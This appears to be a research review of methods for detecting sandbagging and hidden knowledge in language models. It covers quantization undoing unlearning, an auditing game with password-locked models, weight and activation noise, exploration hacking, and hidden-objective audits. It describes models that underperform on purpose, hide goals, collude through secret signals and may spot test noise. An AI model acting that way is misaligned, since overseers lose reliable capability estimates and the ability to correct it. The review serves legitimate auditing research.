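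Rounding a model's weights also disturbs them, and it can bring back much of the knowledge that training had suppressed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, trained models to forget either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits. Their two main methods were gradient ascent, which makes the text to be forgotten less likely, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats it as an example of a bad answer. Both need an added constraint to keep the model from losing other knowledge. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

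| Model | Unrounded | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping outputs on other text similar | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, keeping outputs on other text similar | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on other text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, with training on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

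The second row is a control. Rounding did not help a model that had never trained on the novels, so the unlearned models' high scores must come from knowledge still in their weights. Noise experiments would benefit from the same kind of control, a model known to lack the ability.

Zhang and colleagues report that unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Part of the increase comes from how they calculated it. In their main example, the share rises from 13% to 89%, but the 89% compares the rounded model with a rounded original, which had also lost some knowledge. Compared with the unrounded original, it is 76%. The difference is larger on the news articles. Wang and colleagues, using the unrounded original for both figures, give an increase from 13% to 54%, which is still a serious failure of unlearning.

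Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. Suppose a weight was 0.32 and unlearning moved it to 0.34. If 4-bit rounding allows only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.3, and the change is gone. With 8 bits, the allowed values are 16 times closer together, so the two weights become 0.319 and 0.338, and most of the change survives.

Random noise does not pull weights towards shared values as rounding does. Adding 0.07 to both weights gives 0.39 and 0.41, which are as far apart as before. A result with rounding is therefore not direct evidence about what random noise will do.

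But this explanation is incomplete, because some weights cross a rounding boundary. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.34 to 0.36, the rounded weight moves from 0.3 to 0.4. When weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a change of 0.02 crosses a boundary one time in five. Rounding then erases four fifths of the changes and makes the remaining fifth five times larger, so the average change stays the same. Most individual weights do end up equal to the original's, but the combined effect of unlearning doesn't necessarily disappear.

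Wang and colleagues offer the rival explanation that rounding disturbs the weights enough to push the model out of the narrow region where it has forgotten. They use the expansion above, with the rounding error in place of ε. The errors are plausibly large enough. If the largest weight in a block is 0.1, 4-bit rounding produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0036, which is within the range of Tice and colleagues' noise sweep. With 8 bits, the errors are 16 times smaller and their effect through curvature is 256 times smaller, which also explains why 8-bit rounding does so little.

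To help separate the two explanations, a researcher could add random noise to an unlearned model, using noise with the same standard deviation as the rounding error. If the forgotten text came back as strongly as it does after rounding, curvature would be the better explanation, and the rounding results would support using random noise to find hidden abilities. If only rounding brought the text back, the shared values would matter more.

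Later work has shown that the failure depends on how the model unlearns. Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses a higher learning rate on selected parts of the network. With gradient ascent, it reduced recall of the novels after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4, but knowledge of related material also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during training, on the weights where forgetting is most sensitive. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) puts the unlearning into a small set of added weights and merges them with the model before rounding, which makes the unlearning more robust. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of unlearned knowledge at 8 or 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), verbatim recall of the novels after 4-bit rounding was only 0.87.

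These newer results could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the suppression now survives rounding. Wang and colleagues train models to keep the suppression after rounding, so a model that passes the rounding test may still contain the text.

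## The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

In the noise experiments so far, the researchers knew which models were underperforming, which an auditor wouldn't know. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues published the results of an auditing game in which a red team built five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The blue team did badly. It didn't use weight noise, but the researchers later tested weight noise on the same models, and it worked much less well than it had on models given a simple instruction to fail.

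### Five models in disguise

Each team had three or four people. The red team made two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, by adding password locks to Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Under the rules, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given its password. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest, and none was allowed to score more than 5 points below the model it came from.

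The tests covered reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), programming (BigCodeBench), expert-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), hacking challenges in which the model uses software tools to find hidden text (Intercode CTF), and noughts and crosses against a perfect player.

The red team trained Cedar and Oak to imitate a much weaker model, so they made mistakes that a weaker model really makes. In an earlier trial game, the blue team had caught a model trained on deliberately bad answers because it made mistakes such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. The red team also gave some models, including honest ones, odd but harmless habits such as using double negatives or switching languages halfway through an answer. Extra layers that did nothing made Yew, a small model, look larger, so its scores seemed suspiciously low for its apparent size.

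In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to look for signs of deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The table shows the team's estimated probability, in percent, that each model was sandbagging.

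| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | honest | 92 | 92 |
| Cedar | sandbagging | 25 | 96 |
| Maple | honest | 91 | 49 |
| Oak | sandbagging | 93 | 49 |
| Yew | honest | 95 | 95 |

To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every honest one. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five honest would have classified three correctly. The team's first report recommended deploying only one model, Cedar.

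The team had better evidence than these results suggest. The probes pointed to Cedar in the first phase, but the team didn't trust them, partly because double negatives triggered them in Baobab. In the second phase, the team ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges, the only test on which Oak was sandbagging, and it never trained Yew. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates to meet the thresholds. One blue team and a handful of models are too few to estimate how often an audit would fail.

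### Noise on Cedar and Oak

After the game, the two teams worked together on methods that the blue team could have used, including weight noise. By then both teams knew which models were sandbagging, so even a good result would have been weak evidence that the blue team could have won the game with weight noise.

They used low-rank noise. They first checked that it reproduced Tice and colleagues' results on models instructed to fail, where the improvement ratio was typically about 2. Then they ran the sweep on Cedar and Oak, with and without the passwords in the prompt. Picking the best of many scores inflates the ratio, but it does so for the unlocked models too.

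The average ratio was 1.094 ± 0.116 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 ± 0.076 on tasks where they performed well (p = 0.018). The numbers after the ± must describe the spread of individual ratios, because the difference would be far from significant if they were standard errors. The averages probably differ, but this is little help in judging one model on one test. If both sets of ratios were normally distributed, a randomly chosen sandbagging case would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen case of good performance only about 66% of the time.

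The comparison with a ratio of 2 slightly understates how well the method worked, because Cedar and Oak had less performance to recover than that ratio implies. Cedar scored 75% on BIG-Bench Hard without its password and 90% with it, so full recovery would give a ratio of only 1.20. The password ratio averages 1.48 across Cedar's results on four of the tests and Oak's on the hacking challenges. Noise recovered about a fifth of what the password did, but this estimate is rough because the average for noise covers a somewhat different set of tests.

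Noise did much better in a few cases. Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, slightly higher than with the password. But noise also raised the unlocked model's scores, often by almost as much. Taylor and colleagues plot ratios for the original Llama model, but they did not run the sweep on Baobab, Maple or Yew, so we don't know how often noise would have made the honest models in the game look suspicious.

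The method also worked on tasks with tools, though less clearly than on plain questions. The difficulty with these tasks is the amount of computation required. Taylor and Bloom, who co-wrote the paper, call noise "surprisingly computationally intensive" in a commentary on the study, but neither the commentary nor the paper gives a figure. A sweep of 500 noisy runs, like the one in the earlier study, would mean 39,000 attempts at the 78 hacking challenges, and a single attempt can take many steps.

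### Poor elicitation or concealment

To find out what the noise was detecting, Taylor and colleagues compared each improvement ratio with how far the model scored below the original Llama on the same test. The correlation was 0.74, and the relationship was about the same with and without the password. They conclude that noise detects poor elicitation in general, whether or not it is intentional.

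Part of this correlation comes from how they calculated it. A low score without noise increases the fall from the original model. It also increases the ratio, which is the best score divided by the score without noise. A score that was low by chance would therefore raise both numbers even if noise had no effect.

Oak's results at noughts and crosses support their reading better. The original model scored 100%, while Oak scored 37% without its password and 39% with it. Noise raised Oak's score considerably. The paper's appendix describes this as a test on which Oak sandbags, but the password raised the score by only 2 points, far less than the game's definition of sandbagging requires. Training had probably disrupted Oak's play by accident, and noise undid some of the damage. Oak's underperformance on hacking challenges may instead have spread to this task, which also involves tools, in a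 form that the password doesn't unlock. The scores don't show which explanation is correct.

Taylor and Bloom argue that a password lock has the same structure as innocent poor elicitation, since in both cases the model would do better with a different prompt. If so, even a perfect measure of lost performance could not identify concealment. They suggest that future games could use models that understand that they are underperforming on purpose. They have released one that may qualify, called Willow, which was not ready in time for this game. Willow first learned from instructions to underperform, and was then trained with reinforcement learning to remove the obvious signs. If noise improved Willow's performance much more than that of honest models with equally large shortfalls, that would be evidence that the effect of noise depends on concealment itself.

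An auditor could also ask the same questions, with the same answer format, in a setting that doesn't look like a test. If noise raises the score only in the test setting, a bad answer format is an unlikely explanation. This check would miss a model like Cedar, which underperforms wherever its password is absent.

### Why a lock might resist noise

A model prompted to fail would give good answers without that instruction, so noise can restore its performance by making it ignore the instruction. A locked model gives weak answers by default, so the noise has to disrupt that habit without ruining the model's underlying ability. Cedar and Oak may be especially hard to disrupt because they learned to produce a weaker model's answers directly. Their training didn't require them to work out the right answer and then avoid it, so there may be no such step for noise to interrupt.

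But the two locked models in the earlier study also did badly by default, and they had ratios of 5.0 and 3.12. Their low starting scores explain some of the difference. The model with a ratio of 5.0 started from 20% at most, while the lowest score for either Cedar or Oak in the game was 28%. Tice and colleagues also trained their locks on the same dataset they used for testing, whereas the red team kept the game's tests out of its training data and so needed underperformance that would carry over to new tasks. This may have made the red team's locks harder to break, but no published experiment appears to have varied starting score and training data separately.

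Research on the internals of locked models suggests that the type of lock matters. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Each was made to underperform in four ways: by instruction, by fine-tuning, by reinforcement learning, and by circuit breaking, which is extra training that pushes a model's internal values away from what they were.

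When an instruction, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning made a model underperform, early layers usually set a marker, which is a value along one direction of the network's internal state, and a later layer used it to choose the answer. Resetting the marker to its honest value at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96% of the lost accuracy. The reset had to be at a layer after the last one that sets the marker and before the model chooses its answer. Resetting one layer never worked in the circuit-broken models, because many layers had changed the whole internal state.

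If weight noise works by disturbing a marker like this, some trained locks should be as easy to disrupt as an instruction, while locks that spread across many layers should resist disruption. That could explain why the ratios were high on the earlier locked models and low on Cedar and Oak. This is still a guess, because Tan and colleagues overwrote the marker with a known honest value, which is much more precise than adding random numbers to the weights. Running the noise sweep on their 48 locked models would test it directly. Their method can't replace noise in an audit because it requires recordings of both honest and underperforming behaviour, as does switching off selected attention heads.

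### Training on one correct answer

The blue team's most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer. For each model and test, the team looked for a question that Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, consistently got right and the model under test consistently got wrong. The team trained the model on Claude's answer for up to 64 passes, tested it at several points, and kept the version with the highest score. The table shows some results in percent, including runs the researchers added after the game.

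| Model and test | Before | With password | After training on one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75 | 90 | 92 |
| Cedar, hacking challenges | 31 | 58 | 59 |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 37 | 45 | 54 |
| Cedar, noughts and crosses | 59 | 96 | 100 |
| Oak, hacking challenges | 28 | 41 | 64 |
| Baobab (honest), GPQA Diamond | 55 | none | 65 |
| Baobab (honest), noughts and crosses | 28 | none | 98 |
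| Llama 3.1 8B (honest), BIG-Bench Hard | 61 | none | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (honest), hacking challenges | 57 | none | 63 |

Training did better than the password in all five sandbagging rows. The average improvement ratio in those rows is 1.71, far above the 1.094 for noise. Training also needed fewer runs than noise. Not counting the training itself, testing five trained versions on the hacking challenges takes 390 attempts, or 1% of the attempts in a 500-run noise sweep.

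Training raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 36 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so unlocking hidden capabilities explains only part of the gain. The original Llama 3.3 70B reached 63% after the same kind of training, and Oak ended up at about the score it would have reached without the red team's changes. Most of the extra improvement therefore probably came from repairing damage the red team had caused by accident.

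Honest models also improved. The blue team wrongly concluded that Baobab was sandbagging, partly because its score on GPQA Diamond rose by 10 points. The noughts-and-crosses results are weak evidence about hidden ability, because the opponent always responds the same way and a model can win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

Training therefore has the same problem as noise when used to detect sandbagging, but it is much better at bringing out a model's full performance, which is all the tester needs for many capability tests. According to *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's public summary of the study, detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways too.

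### When there is no correct answer to train on

The demonstration has to come from the test in question, because examples from other tests don't reliably help. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on other tests barely raised its hacking score. If a model underperforms on only one dangerous skill, that skill could therefore stay hidden unless the tester has a correct example of it.

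Perhaps no one can write such an example for open-ended work like research. Taylor and colleagues also warn that copying another model's answers could disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive way of thinking.

Training a sandbagging model on poor examples recovers less of its ability than training it on good ones. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* describes experiments that trained sandbagging models with weaker supervisors. With a very weak supervisor, the share of true ability recovered fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, reinforcement learning then brought back part of the sandbagging, because the model learned to answer correctly during training while still underperforming in deployment.

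Weight noise requires a way to score answers but no demonstration of a correct one, so it is most promising for tasks whose answers are hard to produce but easy to check, such as finding a working software exploit. Testers usually use reinforcement learning for such tasks, but a sandbagging model might defeat it by never giving an answer worth rewarding. If a noisy copy of the model succeeded even once, the tester could train the original model on that answer. The game did not test this combination of noise and training.

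Noise could also help a tester who can run a model and modify its weights but can't train it. The AI Security Institute points out that outside testers cannot always train a model. Taylor and colleagues spread their one-answer training across eight high-end graphics processors to have enough memory, whereas adding noise takes little more memory than running the model. A tester who can only send prompts can't use either method.

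No 2026 system card from a developer or report from a government institute is known to describe using weight noise to test for sandbagging, though developers may use it without publishing the results. Based on the game, Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on correct examples before testing them for dangerous capabilities. For detection, the institute's summary singles out linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts that people can interpret more easily. On the current evidence, a tester who has a correct example and permission to train the model has little reason to start with weight noise.

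## Activation noise, kept secrets and locked mathematics

A tester who can modify a model while it runs can add random numbers to its activations, the values that each layer passes to the next, instead of changing most of its weights. This takes less work and is easy to undo. Repeatedly testing a model with noise in its weights or activations is called fuzzing, after the practice of testing software with random inputs. Researchers have used it to look for withheld abilities and to get models to disclose information they normally don't.

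### What the noise does at each token

If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adding a matrix of random numbers E to the weights changes the output to

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex.

The change, Ex, depends on the input x and is the same if the layer gets x again. For a different input y, the correlation between the two changes is the cosine of the angle between x and y, so similar inputs get similar changes.

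Activation noise adds random numbers to the output, so the change no longer depends on x, and it matters when the program draws the numbers. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) draw new numbers for every layer each time the network runs, so each token it writes gets new noise. Most of the other experiments in this section add the same random vector at every token.

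| Noise | Change to the layer's output | Correlation between the changes at two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh activation noise | a new random vector each time | 0, even if the inputs are identical |
| Weight noise | Ex | the cosine of the angle between the inputs |
| Fixed activation vector | the same vector each time | 1, however different the inputs are |

In the corridor example, fresh noise would be like flipping a coin for every move, while a fixed vector would be like flipping a coin once for the whole rollout. The comparison is loose because later layers combine the added vector with information from the text, so the same vector can have different effects in different contexts.

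Adding a fixed vector is also a very restricted form of weight noise, because it has the same effect as changing the layer's biases. In Qwen2.5-7B, that means changing 3,584 numbers in a model with more than 7 billion.

### A followed hint and a toddler's arithmetic

In 2025 Fabien Roger, who had worked on both password-locked models and the weight-noise test for sandbagging, added fixed random vectors to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 7 of 28. He varied the vectors' length and sampled the answers at temperature 1.

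Roger tested whether the model would admit to following a hint. He showed it several solved multiple-choice questions in which a small square followed the correct option. In the next question the square followed a wrong option, and the model usually picked that option when it had to answer without written reasoning. When he asked why, it usually didn't mention the square. With noise, it mentioned the square more often. He counted an answer as an admission if it contained the words "square" and "mark". This measure is crude, but in a control with the squares removed from the examples, the model never used both words, so the noise wasn't simply making it talk about squares.

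He got a similar result when he told the model he was four years old and asked how Santa makes presents. Noise made the word "fiction" more common in the answers. This is weaker evidence about secrets, since a model that plays along with a small child wouldn't deny to an adult that Santa is fictional.

Roger also told the model to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who can't count. Noise greatly increased the share of correct answers when the model had to answer immediately, but helped only moderately when it could write out its reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the model's tendency to work step by step often overrode the instruction to fail, so there was less performance left to recover. In the small reproduction with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the instruction to fail instead made the model skip its reasoning. The amount of performance that noise can recover may therefore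 depend on how a particular model carries out the instruction to fail.

### Training the vector instead of drawing it

Most random vectors have very little effect. In a layer with 4,096 values, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only 1/64 along any direction chosen in advance. If a behaviour depends on one direction, a random vector must be about 64 times as long as a vector pointing along that direction to push equally far along it, and its other components disturb everything else.

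Andrew Mack (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, or MELBO, proposed training the vector instead. The method adds a vector v at an early layer and adjusts it by gradient ascent until it changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In the simplest version it maximises

Σ_i Σ_t ‖z_it(v) − z_it(0)‖², with the length of v fixed at R,

where z_it(v) is the later layer's activation at token t of prompt i when v is added, and z_it(0) is the activation without it. The formula contains no correct answers and no description of a desired behaviour. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and a tester can also force the vectors to be at right angles to each other to get more variety. Someone then has to look at what each vector does.

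The length R needs tuning. If it is too small, the vector has no interesting effect, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the prompts he tried, Mack found an intermediate length that produced fluent and varied answers. He had the impression that random vectors have no such length. Random vectors as long as the useful trained ones mostly led to a rewording of the usual answer, if they changed it at all. He thinks this is because deep networks dampen most random disturbances, so a short vector that still has a large effect ten or twenty layers later must point in a direction the network uses.

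In one test he trained 32 vectors on a single request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most only led to a reworded refusal, but one made the model treat the request as a question about the game Minecraft. The model with this vector also gave instructions for the game when asked how to tame a cat. Researchers hope to get this consistency across contexts from weight noise. But a perturbation that brings out a behaviour can also damage related knowledge. With the vector added, the model gave wrong instructions for taming a wolf in Minecraft, though it gave the right ones without the vector.

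In Roger's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, MELBO vectors got the model to admit to the hint more efficiently than random vectors did. He also noticed that trained vectors sometimes made the model more erratic than random vectors eight times as long, so a vector's length is a poor measure of how much it disturbs a model.

### The locked mathematics model

Roger's hardest test used a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that Greenblatt and colleagues had password-locked on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. Without the password, the model imitates Pythia-1B and solves about 3% of the problems, compared with 65% when it is given the password.

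Roger added random vectors while the model worked on 32 problems. At temperature 0, where the model always writes its top-rated token, the vectors gave no improvement. At temperature 1, the best of 100 vectors gave a small improvement, some of which may be luck. If the model's true accuracy were 3%, no vector changed it, and each vector was tried once on each problem, there would still be a 78% chance that the best vector's score was at least 4 out of 32 (12.5%).

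The model's performance with the password also stayed almost unchanged until the noise became quite strong. But the lock kept working under the weaker noise too, which counts against the argument that noise breaks concealment first.

Even a small improvement from noise could be useful if training can build on it, just as exploration in reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success to reward. Roger tested this with expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each round, his program sampled 640 answers, kept 64, favouring correct ones, and trained the model on them for 48 passes. He added noise to the model during sampling, then tested the trained model on 100 problems without noise. He tried several layers and noise settings, but noise never really helped.

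One reason may be that expert iteration already had correct answers to learn from. A model that is right 3% of the time gives about 19 correct answers in 640 samples without any noise, so noise could add little by finding a few more. Noise would be more valuable on problems where ordinary sampling finds no correct answers. The successes found with noise may also have been mostly easy problems solved in the weak model's style, which would teach the locked model little about its better style.

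A trained vector did much better on the same model. In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack describes a faster way to find MELBO vectors. It approximates how a vector v added at layer 10 changes the activations at layer 20, using

Δ(v) ≈ Σ_j α_j (exp(a_j · v) − 1) b_j.

Each a_j is a direction to which the network responds strongly, b_j is the change it causes at layer 20, and α_j is its strength. Mack used the directions a_j as the vectors to try. He trained 512 of them on 8 MATH questions, picked the best on 32 others, and tested it on 100 more. Accuracy rose from 3% to 23%, which recovers (23 − 3)/(65 − 3), or 32%, of the accuracy hidden by the lock. Choosing among 512 vectors can't have inflated this result, because the final test used separate questions. With 100 questions, the true accuracy is probably between about 15% and 31%.

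This recovery is still partial. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a single good demonstration often restores most of a locked model's performance on tasks with long written answers. But training the vector, like using weight noise, requires only a way to score answers.

Weight noise gave an improvement ratio of 5.0 on a locked DeepSeek Math model. The trained vector's rise from 3% to 23% is a ratio of 7.7, so by this measure weight noise did better than random vectors but worse than the trained vector. This ranking is uncertain because the three tests differ in many ways.

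| | Random vector | Trained vector | Weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 32 MATH problems | 100 MATH problems | GSM8K, which is easier |
| What changes | activations at one layer | activations at one layer | weights in all linear layers |
| Versions tried | 100 | 512 | about 500 |
| Questions used to pick the best version | the test questions | 32 other questions | the test questions |
| Outcome | no gain at temperature 0, small gain at temperature 1 | 3% to 23% | ratio of 5.0 |

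The locks may differ as well. Tice and colleagues write in their methods section that they used a model locked on MATH, but in a note to their results they write that the lock's training data matched the test, which was GSM8K. If the methods section is right, the lock wasn't trained on GSM8K's school problems and may have been weaker on them. Running all three methods on the same locked model, then testing the best version of each on new questions, would settle most of this.

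### Models that avoid what training would reward

The locked mathematics model has no strategy for dealing with training, but a more capable model might. If it could tell which answers would earn a reward, it could avoid giving them, and reinforcement learning would have nothing to reinforce. This is called exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as a model strategically changing what it explores during training to influence the result.

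Roger gives an example in which the reward is especially rare. A developer may use one copy of a model to check another copy's work. If neither is trustworthy, the two might share a secret signal for letting bad work pass. A tester can easily check a suspected signal by attaching it to bad work and seeing whether the checker still objects. But every wrong guess gets a reward of zero, so a model can keep the secret just by never writing the signal.

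A model can make the rewarded answer extremely unlikely under its own weights, but noise might still help because the model can't control which random numbers the tester adds. If noise made it write the signal once in 10,000 answers, about 6,900 noisy answers would give an even chance of seeing it at least once. This works only if the noise disrupts the model's avoidance of the rewarded answer and leaves its knowledge intact.

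The tester could then train the model directly on the successful answer, as Roger did with the locked model. The corrections in PSN-RLVR and C3PO would be a poor fit here, because they down-weight or discard the kind of answer that a model deliberately avoids.

To study exploration hacking, Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to underperform on certain tasks, then tried to recover its ability with reinforcement learning. A model only told to underperform on a programming test recovered within 100 training steps, while one trained to underperform was still well below its original level after more than 500. How a model failed mattered more than how reliably it failed. On multiple-choice questions, a model that aimed for any wrong answer improved from 25% to over 50%, but one that followed a fixed rule unrelated to the question didn't improve. A fixed rule makes the answers to a question more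 alike, so GRPO has fewer differences in reward to learn from.

They also trained models to underperform only when the prompt contained a sign of a safety test. One such model passed about 65% of coding tests normally and about 20% when the sign was present. Reinforcement learning recovered part of the ability when the training to underperform had been short, but failed when it had been longer. This is less reassuring than the result of Greenblatt and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning often restored the abilities of models trained to imitate a weaker one. The models here had instead learned a strategy for failing.

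Jang and colleagues then tested weight noise as a way to detect the locked models. With the sign in the prompt, the coding score rose at moderate noise levels and then fell. Without the sign, the score only fell as the noise increased. They used three random seeds and found a similar pattern on a biology test. But they added noise only to the LoRA adapter, the small set of extra weights that contains the lock. An auditor who receives a finished model would usually have to add noise to all the weights, and much of it would disrupt the ability instead of the lock.

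They did not use noise during reinforcement learning, so whether it could overcome exploration hacking is still untested. Training on good answers worked quickly. Ten steps raised the biology test score from 80% to 98%. On the coding test, about 100 steps of training on quality-filtered answers from a smaller Qwen model were enough even for the strongly locked model. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model might respond to such training by performing well when it detects that it is being trained and continuing to underperform otherwise.

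All these models were trained to resist. Jang and colleagues also found that some unmodified frontier models reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they have enough information about their training. The models did so more often when they discovered the information in their surroundings than when the prompt supplied it. Reasoning about a strategy is still far from carrying it out through a whole training run, and Jang and colleagues found that a lack of inclination to act on such plans held the models back more than an inability to make them.

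### A hidden goal

A secret can also concern the model itself. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers tested auditors with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. They added a fixed random vector to the model's middle layers and asked it what might explain its odd behaviour. At the most effective noise strength they tested, about 0.7% of its answers revealed the goal, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise.

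They considered this a negative result, though the rate had risen about fivefold. An auditor would need roughly 100 noisy answers for an even chance of one disclosure, compared with 350 to 700 ordinary ones. Collecting 100 answers is easy, but the auditor doesn't know the goal and would have to pick out the one true answer from about 99 others, some of which may describe goals the model made up. Noise is much more useful when the auditor can check each claim, for instance by testing whether the model behaves as though it has the supposed goal.

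This model may also have been a poor subject for the method, because the researchers had trained it specifically not to reveal its goal. One of them compares the outcome to a reflex. Alcohol impairs planning more than reflexes, and noise might likewise disrupt a model that reasons about keeping a secret more than one that has simply learned to avoid the topic. That would fit the weak results on Cedar and Oak, which had learned to give a weaker model's answers directly. But this is only an analogy, and the audit tried just one way of adding activation noise.

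An earlier experiment, *Poser* (2024), was more encouraging. Clymer, Juang and Field gave a tester pairs of models that behaved alike on every input the tester could use, although one model in each pair was misaligned. Activation noise was the most effective method they tried for identifying the misaligned model. Telling two models apart is easier than learning what one of them is hiding, because any consistent difference in how they respond to noise is enough.

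### Models that notice the noise

If a model can tell that someone has added noise, it may treat the noise as a sign that it is being tested. In May 2026 LawZero, a research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, published evidence that models can detect noise in their activations. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues showed a model two sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which sentence that was. They used either Gaussian noise or dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. The four models they focused on, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, were all at least about 80% accurate at suitable strengths of disturbance, and the two Qwen models reached 100%.

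Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether the noise made the models pick the disturbed sentence regardless of the question. They asked easy questions about the same kind of sentence pair, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would get half of these right. The models got at least 95% right over a range of noise levels that they could detect.

Identifying the kind of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing this without examples, and the result depended heavily on the wording. When the choice was between "dropout" and "noise", it correctly answered "noise" at most 15.5% of the time, because it was strongly biased towards the word "dropout". With "masking" and "jitter" as the options, it correctly labelled noise as "jitter" up to 89.6% of the time. With nine labelled pairs in the prompt, its average accuracy on the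 two kinds of disturbance was above 70%.

Fornasiere and colleagues worry that such signals could let a model distinguish training from ordinary use, since developers have traditionally used dropout in training. They expect the signal to be fairly easy to remove. For fuzzing, the concern is that a model might learn to keep underperforming whenever it notices noise. Nobody has shown a model doing this, and the experiment made detection easier by leaving the rest of the text undisturbed for comparison. The study didn't test whether models notice weight noise, which affects every token and so would leave no clean text for comparison.

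A tester should also keep noisy copies away from the public, because noise weakens safety training. Shahani and Scheutz found that adding noise made most of the open models they tested more likely to comply with harmful requests.
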